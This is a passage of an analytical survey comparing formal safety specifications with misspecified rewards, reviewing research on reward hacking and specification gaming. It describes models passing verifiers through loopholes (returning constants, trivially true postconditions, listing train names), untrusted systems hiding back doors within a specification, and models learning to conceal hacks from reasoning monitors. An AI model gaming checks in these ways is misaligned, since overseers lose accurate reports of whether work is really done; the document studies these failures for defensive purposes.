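A safety specification has to exclude dangerous outputs, but it doesn't have to describe everything people want. Let S be the set of outputs that are really safe and C the set that the specification accepts. Safety only requires that C be contained in S, so the specification's writer can reject many safe outputs to be sure of rejecting all the dangerous ones. Dalrymple and colleagues call such requirements conservative, meaning sufficient for safety but not necessary. If C is contained in S, an optimizer can maximize any score within C, under any amount of optimization pressure, and the result will still be safe.

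This is a strong reply to the argument that optimizers use up whatever the specification omits. In the earlier payment program, users needed 20 units of protection against timing leaks. An author unsure of that figure can require 30, and optimizing for speed will not reduce the protection below that level. But strictness helps only with properties the specification covers, so the author has to know which harms to guard against, though not exactly where each becomes serious.

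The same strategy applies to the world model, which can include possibilities that could not occur. Critics doubt that this works for people. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. If the model allows a person to react to a message in any way, no message is provably safe.

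### Passing by doing nothing

A strict enough specification may accept nothing useful. For example, a car that never leaves the garage doesn't hit anyone, and a DNA synthesis machine that refuses every order never makes a pathogen. One specification Ammann gives as an example is an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A system that does nothing adds no risk by that measure, so it always passes.

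The refusing machine doesn't exploit a specification that serves only as a safety filter, because it really is safe. Its owner has wasted money and will look for a better one. A separate score can measure usefulness, and since a refusing machine scores badly, optimizing for that score favors other members of C. This again puts pressure on the properties that the specification omits, so adding the score is a good solution only if the specification covers the serious harms.

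Doing nothing can also be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a definition under which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. For example, a robot might fail to bring a patient her medicine, leaving her with a utility of 0.4 instead of 0.9. The robot has harmed her if the default is 0.9, because such robots normally bring the medicine, but not if the default is 0.4, because she would otherwise have had no robot. So the choice of default determines whether the specification accepts an idle robot.

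Another reply is to put usefulness into the specification. Most of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* do this. The DNA machine has to accept sequences with beneficial uses as well as reject dangerous ones, and the driving system has to meet both safety and functionality requirements. Ammann likewise wants to certify controllers for performance as well as safety. A machine that refuses every order then fails verification, but the usefulness requirement is itself a proxy. An optimizer might meet it with a machine that accepts an easy set of beneficial sequences and refuses the rest. If the safety requirements are sound, the only loss is some usefulness.

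Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a specification be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely and "relieve optimisation pressure". A system can completely satisfy a requirement to keep the risk of injury below one in a million, but it can never finish maximizing profit. This matches the earlier finding that an optimizer that only has to pass does much less damage than one that also has a score to raise. But some of their own examples include such a score. In one, an AI system must allocate a data center's computing power efficiently, within legal and security limits. Unless someone decides how much efficiency is enough, the pressure continues after the system meets the safety requirements.

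If only useless systems pass, developers will want to relax the specification until useful ones pass too, and each relaxation may introduce a loophole. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used advanced AI only for tasks they could formally verify. Developers will be more tempted to relax the specification if that fraction is small.

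### Proof from a system nobody trusts

Proof, unlike most ways of judging an AI system, requires no confidence in how the system works or how its developers trained it. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that people can demand a safety proof for each action that an inscrutable system recommends, and can check the proof whether or not the system shares their goals. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise place no conditions on how developers produced the AI system. Governments that distrust each other could each check a proof certificate without relying on the other's word.

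This may be the most distinctive advantage of proof, but it makes the quality of the specification more important. An untrusted system might search for loopholes that a programmer working in good faith would never use, so a specification good enough for checking a colleague's work may be far too weak for checking an adversary's.

### Proofs as a standard for AI-written code

Many people who work on program verification make a narrower claim that needs no formal definition of harm. Amrollahi and colleagues want benchmarks for AI-written code to require proofs as well as tests. They describe a cycle in which models do well on a benchmark, researchers find bugs that its tests missed, and someone adds more tests. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, roughly a third of the solutions that had passed failed. Extra tests for SWE-Bench, which uses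 real bugs from open-source projects, exposed 92 incorrect patches.

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs for 189 small tasks from the Verina benchmark. If a program passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 to prove it wrong. Claude proved 29 of its 142 passing programs correct and none wrong, which left 113 undecided. GPT-5.1 proved 35 of its 136 correct and none wrong.

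The experiment found no program that passed its tests and provably violated its specification. The researchers concede that most of the undecided programs are probably correct, and that a stronger prover would settle more of them. They were measuring how often a model could justify its code, which was not very often. The six repaired bugs are better evidence against tests, because in each case the faulty code passed the project's own tests but violated the specification. But the researchers already knew what each bug was when they wrote the specification, and they selected the six from about twenty attempts. A specification written before the bugs were known might have missed some of them.

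Amrollahi and colleagues also answer the objection that models could game proofs just as they game tests. They say this would take either a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, which they consider rare, or a specification that doesn't capture the intent, and "only the second is a live attack surface". Their remedy is for human experts to review each specification when they build the benchmark, so that the same review serves every model evaluated later. If the review is good, proof is a better standard than tests, but the reviewers have to anticipate loopholes before seeing what an optimizer does with the specification.

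### What its defenders concede

Supporters of proof acknowledge that it depends on specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and warn that a proxy for harm may agree with people's judgment in normal situations but diverge from it under optimization, so a specification "may need to be highly accurate in order to remain robustly reliable", especially with a strong optimizer. Ammann, who co-wrote that paper and now directs ARIA's program, writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Amrollahi and colleagues say they don't claim that proofs eliminate specification error. One of them, Miranda, adds in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) that the only thing left to judge in a formalized proof is whether the theorem is the one its author meant.

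Given these concessions, the two sides disagree mainly about how much a good specification can cover. Tegmark and Omohundro would postpone requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with easier ones. They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Even that specification has a gap, because a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, but security engineers know how to narrow it.

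ARIA's program has moved in the same direction. Its original aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the program has turned to verification tools and their uses, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thinks most of the original plan is too immature to help soon, and also considers software security the part worth keeping.

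For broader goals, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too, and that better AI will make specifications easier to write. AI systems could propose specifications, criticize them, and find cases where two candidates conflict. But people would then have to place some trust in those systems, which proof was supposed to make unnecessary, because an unreliable system could overlook a gap or leave one on purpose. Ammann lists as an open question how much help people can get from AI systems in this work without knowing how well aligned those systems are.

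## How a specification gap differs from a misspecified reward

Both sides accept that specifications have gaps, but they disagree about whether a gap does the same damage under optimization as a flawed reward, the subject of most research on Goodhart effects in AI. In reinforcement learning, a model tries outputs or actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Programmers may write the reward function by hand, but developers of language models often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Either kind is misspecified if it ranks some worse behavior above better behavior.

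A reward model estimates quality and is sometimes wrong, but when it works well, it gives better answers higher scores. A sound verifier gives exact verdicts, but it gives all accepted outputs the same score. The exactness prevents some Goodhart effects, and the tied scores limit how far optimization can go but also make some failures harder to see.

### What exactness removes and what it leaves

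The four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish are regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. A sound verifier removes part of each.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some random error, so anyone who selects high scores also selects errors that happen to be favorable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect. If the true quality X and the error Z are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

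*s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).*

With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. More selection still improves the answers, but only half as much as it raises the scores.

A verifier checks the stated property without random error, but that property can still be an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Even with a perfect tape measure, a team that did this would sign some tall people who can't play. A pass/fail threshold helps somewhat, because a team that takes anyone over two meters has no reason to prefer the very tallest.

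Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches unusual cases where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and an optimizer will then produce extremely long answers. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, but the people who wrote the specification may have considered only ordinary programs, as with the sorting specification that checks only order and length. The environment model may also be accurate only under ordinary conditions.

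Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher changes students' grades, which teaches them nothing. A sound verifier prevents the equivalent trick because it accepts only programs with a valid proof, unless someone can tamper with the verifier or the specification. But proxy and goal may be linked only by a common cause. Careful programmers probably write code that is easier to verify and also better in ways nobody specified, so among their programs a proof is a sign of general quality. A model trained to produce proofs may produce them without taking the same care, so its proofs may not be a sign of general quality.

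An intervention can also change the world that the proxy describes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that anyone using a model of wind speeds to place windmills must remember that many windmills in one area will alter the wind. Similarly, engineers might prove that a traffic-light controller keeps queues short at last year's traffic levels, but the shorter queues might then attract more cars.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Counting the dead cobras accurately wouldn't have prevented this. A sound verifier stops an adversary from passing off a false proof, but the adversary can still choose among the outputs that pass. If two programs meet the specification and one has a hidden back door that the specification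 doesn't forbid, both score 1. The adversary loses no reward by submitting the one with the back door, whereas a graded reward might have given it a lower score.

### When optimizing a proxy can make things worse

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of a proxy that optimization can turn against its goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards possibly discounted. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

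*J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).*

If the first reward is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. The robot then scores higher for cleaning the attic, which is worth 1, than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 together. The proxy and the true reward are therefore hackable, meaning that a higher proxy score can come with a lower true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the pair is unhackable. Any choice of rooms with a higher proxy score includes at least one more rewarded room, and the kitchen is worth no more than that room. Leaving something out of a reward can therefore be harmless,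 depending on how the values compare.

Their main theorem shows that a proxy rarely meets this standard. On the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or one is trivial, meaning every policy earns the same amount of it.

The argument is simplest for policies that can depend on past events. If neither reward is trivial and the pair is unhackable, some policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. A robot can mix these two by flipping a weighted coin at the start. Suppose some other policy earns as much true reward as a mixture that chooses the best policy with 40 percent probability, but as much proxy reward as a 60 percent mixture. This policy has a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the 50 percent mixture, so the pair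 is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. In an unhackable pair, the two percentages must therefore agree for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. As long as two policies in the set behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The deterministic policies in a finite environment are one such set. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so the one somebody has written down may still be hackable.

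### Why ties escape the definition

A verifier either accepts or rejects an output. Hacking, by definition, requires the proxy to rise while the true value falls, so when single outputs are compared, a specification is hackable exactly when it rejects some output that is better than one it accepts. Suppose the robot's specification requires the attic and the bedroom to be clean. A robot that cleans all three rooms passes and delivers a value of 3, and one that skips the kitchen also passes and delivers 2. No rejected output is worth more than 2, so the specification is unhackable. The robot's value can still drop from 3 to 2, but this doesn't count as hacking because the proxy stays at 1.

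Skalse and colleagues note that a pair of rewards can be unhackable even when one reward ties two policies that the other ranks differently. A vacuous specification that accepts everything is a constant reward, so by this definition it is unhackable with respect to any goal. A system can move from a good passing output to a loophole solution, and fail the intended goal completely, without reward hacking in this sense.

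Ties matter less while a model is still learning to pass, because a policy's score is then its average pass rate, which can rise. Suppose one version of a model passes on 60 percent of its tasks, always with honest solutions, and a later version passes on 90 percent, but half of those solutions use loopholes. If honest solutions are worth 1 and everything else 0, the proxy has risen from 0.6 to 0.9 and the true reward has fallen from 0.6 to 0.45, which is hacking by the strict definition. The theorem implies that if a model may produce any random mixture of outputs, the pass rate is unhackable only if it is constant, if all outputs are equally good, or if all accepted outputs are equally good and all rejected ones equally bad. Real specifications almost never meet any of these conditions.

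The theory of reward hacking applies to training against a verifier, except for changes between policies that pass equally often. For example, a further score or chance could move a model that already passes every time toward worse outputs.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. For instance, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one. The definition counts this as evidence against the proxy, although a robot is unlikely to discover it while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the definition too restrictive. It argues that a good definition should set a threshold for the true reward and count a result below it as hacking, provided the proxy was reasonable to begin with. A threshold seems better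 suited to specifications, since people care whether the accepted output is good enough, regardless of how the score changed during optimization.

### How learned rewards decline

Gao and colleagues measured how a learned reward fails as optimization continues. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90 percent of those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

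They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far optimization had moved the language model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score fits

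*R(d) = d(α − βd)* for best-of-n sampling, and

*R(d) = d(α − β log d)* for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would climb to 1.25 at d = 2.5 and return to zero at d = 5. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data made the decline less severe.

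Regressional Goodhart can't explain the decline on its own, since under the assumptions above it slows the rise in the gold score but never makes the score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, as optimization moves the answers away from those the proxy model was trained on. They expected no adversarial effects because the models of 2022 weren't capable enough, and they warned that their formulas might fail for more capable models.

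Later work has found similar curves with other training methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs when developers train directly on preference data without a reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds it with rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a response should meet. In its medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. In its science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

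The decline is not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in many small artificial environments, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. They explain this pattern by treating the set of all possible policies as a many-sided solid, with each reward pointing in some direction across it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first improves the true reward as well. Each time the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

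The severity of the decline may depend on rare, large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a proxy as the goal plus an error. The effect is weak when the errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, a higher score predicts a worse result among the highest-scoring options. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for a general-purpose AI system, because nobody can write down the true goal, and the distribution of errors can't be known without it. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

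These results concern the top of a scale, but a pass/fail verdict has no values above a pass. Once every output passes, the results matter only if the optimizer is also optimizing another score, such as speed.

### A score that gives no warning

A learned reward, like a verifier, can fail to warn its users when true quality stops improving. In Gao's experiments the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, so someone who looked only at the proxy would see steady progress. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same with an AI judge that awards points under a rubric. They trained models with either a weak or a strong judge and compared the judge's decisions with those of three more capable models. With the weak judge, the reward was highest at or near the end of training, long after the quality of the responses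 had stopped improving.

A numerical reward can help reveal that it is being exploited. It may jump implausibly or exceed what any legitimate solution has scored. If it keeps rising, the optimizer is still changing something, which may prompt someone to look. Verification only gives a pass or a fail, so a model that always passes keeps a score of 1 even if its solutions go from good to terrible. The pass rate can rise during training, but a rise from loopholes looks the same as a rise from better programs. Detecting the problem therefore takes a separate measurement, and people who have a valid proof may see less reason to make one.

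### Rules and trained judges in mathematics

The most direct comparison between an exact check and a learned one comes from mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) studies two kinds of verifiers that decide whether a language model's final answer matches a known correct answer. Rule-based verifiers compare the expressions using hand-written rules. Model-based verifiers are language models that read both answers and judge whether they agree.

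The researchers first tested the verifiers on a fixed set of 8,000 responses that GPT-4o had labeled as right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000. When a rule-based verifier accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99 percent of the time. But the rule-based verifiers accepted only about 86 percent of correct answers on average, because they often failed to match equal expressions or equal quantities such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Models did better on the answers that the rules had rejected, and a small model did better after extra training as a verifier than before it, so the trained verifier looked like a good choice on this test.

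The researchers then used the verifiers as rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The model-based verifiers judged only answers that the rules had rejected. To check whether the reward was still accurate, the researchers regularly had GPT-4o judge a sample of 1,000 responses.

With the trained verifier, the reward and GPT-4o's judgments agreed until about iteration 450. Then the reward surged. The share of answers that GPT-4o considered correct later dropped steeply, and the training run eventually collapsed. The model had learned to get credit for a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or for long stretches of meaningless text. With the rules alone, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's judgments throughout. The best results on mathematics tests averaged 55.0 with the rules, 55.6 with the trained verifier and 57.3 with the untrained one.

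The untrained verifier did best and showed no sign of being gamed in training, but that doesn't prove it is robust. The researchers attacked the verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answers, such as empty symbols, gibberish and prefixes asserting that the answer is correct. The untrained verifier accepted 21.7 percent of answers with such prefixes, and the trained one accepted 35.0 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model they were training was not strong enough to find the untrained verifier's weaknesses.

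Some learned verifiers accept fewer fake answers than others. One that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning accepted hardly any. When the researchers trained a model against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgment. So a check doesn't have to be exact to remain reliable during training, but a low error rate on a fixed test set is clearly not enough to show that it will.

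The study supports one argument for proof, that an optimizer can't easily exploit a checker with precise rules. When the rules were wrong, they had nearly always rejected a correct answer, which lowers performance somewhat but doesn't reward nonsense. The loss grows as models improve, because stronger models solve problems whose correct answers the rules are more likely to reject.

The study can't show what happens when a specification is incomplete. A mathematics problem with a known answer is unusually completely specified, because the answer is most of what anyone wants. If the model had reached correct answers through bad reasoning, neither the rules nor GPT-4o would have detected it, because both checked only the answer. The rules also don't check proofs. Like a verifier, they are strict and unchanging, but they were stable in this experiment because the task left little room for loopholes.

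### An exact check of an incomplete task

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) examines a task whose check is exact but incomplete. A model receives descriptions of trains, some of which go east and some west, and must find a short logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker runs the rule and tests whether it labels every train in the task correctly. Models such as GPT-5 sometimes just listed the names of the eastbound trains. Such a list labels every train correctly, so the checker is right to accept it as meeting the stated condition. But the list isn't a rule and can't be used to label new trains.

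The researchers detected such answers by renaming all the trains and cars and running the same answer again. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They also trained two copies of one model, one with the original checker and one with a checker that included the renaming test. With the original checker, a gap between the model's reward and its score on renamed trains opened in the middle of training and kept widening. The gap stayed near zero with the other checker.

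The experiment covers only one kind of logic puzzle, and the checker tests finitely many labels rather than proving a general property. But it gives fairly direct evidence that an exact checker can still omit a necessary requirement. In the mathematics experiment the model had to fool the checker, but here it only had to meet the checker's requirements. The result is also encouraging, because adding one requirement removed the loophole.

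Mahmoud and colleagues separate the same two problems with less exact checks. They took the criteria that the judge began to credit during training and measured the share that all three stronger models considered unmet. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weak judge but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong judge. Better checking therefore greatly reduced exploitation of the judge's errors.

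Three stronger models preferred the responses of the model trained with the strong judge when they graded with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's responses when they judged overall quality without them. Training had made responses more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Training with a perfect judge would have had the same problem, because the rubrics left out too much of what makes a response good.

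### Detection and repair

The obvious way to detect problems in a learned reward is to compare it with a better measure of the same thing. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends occasional expert audits and evaluators from an unrelated family of models, both kept outside the optimization loop so that the model can't learn to satisfy them too. Developers can also test the check itself before training begins, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does by feeding a verifier many odd inputs to find defects in its code.

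A second verifier for the same specification can't detect a specification gap, because it would correctly accept every loophole solution. Somebody has to check a property that the specification doesn't mention, as Helff and colleagues did when they renamed the trains. To know which property to check, a person has to suspect what is missing or notice something wrong in the outputs.

The repairs also differ. Developers can repair a misspecified reward model by collecting new human judgments and retraining it on the outputs that the optimizer now produces. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Retraining reduces the loss from unfamiliar outputs, but not the loss from random error. *Repairing Reward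 Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less demanding standard than unhackability on all policies, considering only a reference policy and the policy that is best for the current reward.

Developers can also stop early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline, given a limit on how far the proxy reward's direction can be from the true reward's. Stopping early can also help with a specification gap if there is a further score to optimize. In the payment program described earlier, stopping after the second step would have preserved enough protection against timing leaks. But the developers would have had to measure the leaks to know that, and if they had thought to measure them, they could have covered them in the specification.

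| | Misspecified or learned reward | Specification gap with a sound verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The reward ranks some worse outputs above better ones, because of a flawed formula or a reward model's errors. | The specification omits or misdescribes something that matters, so it accepts some bad outputs along with good ones. |
| Visible symptom | The reward keeps rising while a separate measure of quality levels off or falls. Sometimes the reward jumps, as Huang and colleagues observed. | The verdict shows nothing unusual. Every accepted output has a valid proof, and the pass rate may rise as it would with honest progress. |
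| Detection | Compare the reward with stronger judges, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, or test the check with fake answers. | Review the specification and test properties it doesn't state, as Helff and colleagues did by renaming the trains. A second verifier for the same specification doesn't help. |
| Repair | Retrain the reward model on new judgments, as Gao and colleagues discuss, or stop early, as Karwowski and colleagues propose. Errors remain, but they may be smaller. | Add the missing requirement or correct the environment model, then verify again. This closes the known loophole completely and leaves any unknown ones open. |

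## What happened when language models were trained against program verifiers

The most direct evidence comes from three studies that trained language models with the Dafny verifier's result as part of the reward. In one, Tan gave the model a specification and had it write the program. The other two gave the model a program and had it write the specification, so the model could also pass by writing a specification that required very little of the program.

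### Training on a fixed specification

Tan's thesis supervisor was Max Tegmark, a co-author of *Provably safe systems*. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a Dafny translation of programming problems from APPS, a coding benchmark. Each prompt contained an English description, a formal specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held back 265 for evaluation.

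The model wrote eight programs for each training task. A program earned a reward of 1 if it compiled, verified and passed a cheating check, 0.1 if it compiled and passed the check but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. The cheating check compared the program's preconditions and postconditions with the originals. It also rejected commands that turn verification off or make Dafny assume something false, from which it could prove anything. With these obvious ways to cheat blocked, the model mostly had to find programs that met the specification as written.

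The training method subtracts the average reward of the eight programs from each program's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the model more likely to write programs with positive scores. If one program verifies and the other seven compile but fail verification, the successful one scores about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. The update favors the successful program even if it only returns a constant and one of the failures is a serious attempt that lacks a single loop invariant. Tan also turned off the usual penalty for moving far from the original model.

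The average reward on the held-out tasks rose quickly, from 2.2 percent of the maximum before training to a peak of 58.1 percent at step 430. By the last step it had fallen to 53.9 percent, while the reward on the training tasks had reached 75.2 percent, which suggests overfitting. The run took roughly 200,000 calls to the verifier.

These figures are average rewards, which include 0.1 for each program that compiles but fails verification. At the checkpoint with a reward of 58.1 percent, the share of programs that verified was therefore between about 53 percent (if every failed program compiled) and 58 percent (if none did). That is still a very large improvement for a model whose programs had almost never verified.

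### Cowbells and farmland

To see where the reward came from, Tan read the model's answers to five held-out tasks, which the training software had logged at every evaluation. The verified programs were often very short and changed less and less as training went on.

One of the five, Cowbell Packing, requires a program that takes two integers and a list of integers and solves a packing problem. The specification was nearly vacuous, with `result >= 0` as its only postcondition. The model's loophole solution was a single assignment, `result := 0`, which Dafny verified.

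In another task, the model had to compute how much farmland remains on a plot with sides a and b. The prompt included a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that computes ab − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal the helper's value. The model called the helper and returned its result. This is correct for every valid plot. For example, it gives 6 for a 3 by 4 plot.

Tan counts both cases as specification hacking, but only the cowbell program would give its users wrong answers. The farm program would give right ones by calling a helper already in the file, which a human programmer who found it would probably do too. This still harms the training, because Tan wanted the model to learn to construct algorithms, and on this task it could get full reward by copying.

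Tan also describes a milder pattern, in which the model settled on templates that compile but don't verify. This came from the reward, which gave such templates 0.1, and not from the specification.

A feature of the training method probably made the flawed tasks more influential than their number suggests. A task teaches the model something only if its eight programs earn different rewards, because otherwise every program equals the group average. With a pass/fail reward and a probability p that any one program passes, this happens with probability

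*1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.*

An honest task that the model solves 1 percent of the time gives a usable signal on about 8 percent of tries. If a loophole raises the pass rate to 30 percent, the figure is 94 percent. So early in training, when the model can hardly solve anything honestly, much of what it learns about passing may come from tasks with loopholes. (The extra 0.1 for compiling softens this, since it can also create differences within a group.)

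Nobody knows how much of the 58.1 percent came from loopholes. Tan examined 5 of the 265 held-out tasks and calls the analysis diagnostic rather than exhaustive. Tan also defines a hack rate, but that rate counts only verified programs that alter the specification or use a forbidden command. The cowbell program does neither, so it counts as a strict success under that definition.

Scores for other models don't establish whether the 7-billion-parameter model's score is inflated. With up to five attempts per task, Gemini 2.5 Flash verified 36.9 percent of the benchmark's APPS tasks and GPT-5 mini verified 71.6 percent. It is a little suspicious that the smaller model beat Gemini with one attempt, but it had trained on similar tasks and the test sets were not identical. The larger models were also scored against the benchmark's weak specifications, so their scores may be inflated too.

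### Removing the weak specifications

Tan then tried to clean the data, starting from all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the wider benchmark rather than only those from APPS. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the English description, and on how much of the solution the specification leaked. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing. Tan allowed some leakage, reasoning that realistic specifications have flaws.

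The filter kept 29 percent of APPS tasks but 58 percent of tasks from other sources. The lower rate for APPS fits the suspicion that the original training set was unusually weak, though the filter also dropped tasks for being too easy.

On the filtered tasks, training went much worse. The held-out reward started at 0.3 percent, peaked at 24.7 percent at step 120, and fell to 9.7 percent by step 150. The reward on the training tasks fell from 19.7 to 9.0 percent over the same steps, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. Tan thinks the cleaner reward is more closely tied to real skill but rarer, which leaves the model with too little to learn from.

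The final score of 9.7 percent could have come from a model that had stopped producing verified programs and was earning only the 0.1 reward for compiling. A model whose programs nearly all compiled but never verified would score just under 10 percent. The reported rewards are not enough to determine whether this happened.

The difference between 58.1 and 24.7 is not necessarily due to loopholes. The filtered set contained harder tasks, drew on different sources and used a different answer format, and any of these could have lowered the reward even without loopholes.

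### From 9.7 to 31.1 percent

According to the thesis's abstract, a later system raised the verified pass rate on the filtered tasks from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. That system was allowed four attempts per task and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. It also used a different model, Qwen3-30B, with about four times as many parameters, and Tan changed the training software and the reward. Tan says the comparison does not isolate the effect of the error messages.

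The two numbers also measure different things, since 9.7 percent is the average reward for one attempt and 31.1 percent is the share of tasks verified within four attempts. When Tan scores the later system in roughly the same way as the earlier one, the later system gets between 33 and 38 percent at the end of training. At their best checkpoints, the earlier system scores 24.7 percent and the later one between 34 and 39 percent, a much smaller difference than the abstract suggests.

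The verifier's error messages don't seem to have helped the model much within a run. Of 320 logged runs on held-out tasks, 90 ended in a verified program, and 87 of those succeeded on the first try. In training, after a failed first try, the model often replaced its program with an empty or nearly empty one.

For this system, Tan made the penalty for cheating harsher, giving a program that changed the specification or bypassed verification −0.5 instead of 0. The harsher penalty doesn't affect a program like `result := 0`, which breaks no rule. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a stronger safeguard, an audit of the submitted program that can overrule the verifier. The audit ignores the model's written reasoning, because earlier research found that penalizing reasoning that reveals a hack teaches models to hide it. Such an audit could catch the cowbell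 program, but only if the auditor knows the intended task.

### When the model writes the specification

Programmers also need specifications for code that already exists, and writing them is slow. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che et al., 2025) gave models finished Dafny programs and trained them to add preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. A model that writes its own specification can make any program pass the verifier by choosing postconditions that are always true.

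The researchers collected 20,000 Dafny programs, most of them translated from Python, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a reference specification for each. They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, first by imitation on 3,000 examples and then by reinforcement learning on another 4,500 programs. They tested the models on 512 held-out programs.

The models were originally rewarded for specifications that compiled and verified. In response, they left out clauses that were hard to prove and added ones that were trivially true. One specification stated that 500 is at most 5,000 and that the string "abc" equals itself. Another stated that every element of a list was a number "or true", which holds whatever the elements are.

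So Yan and colleagues added what they call a subset reward, for specifications at least as strong as the reference. If *ref* marks the reference and *new* the model's version, Dafny has to prove two claims:

*Pre_ref ⇒ Pre_new* and *Pre_ref ⇒ (Post_new ⇒ Post_ref).*

The new specification must allow every input that the reference allows, and on those inputs it must guarantee at least as much. The first requirement stops a model from passing with a precondition that never holds, and the second stops it from passing with an empty postcondition, unless the reference's postcondition is also empty.

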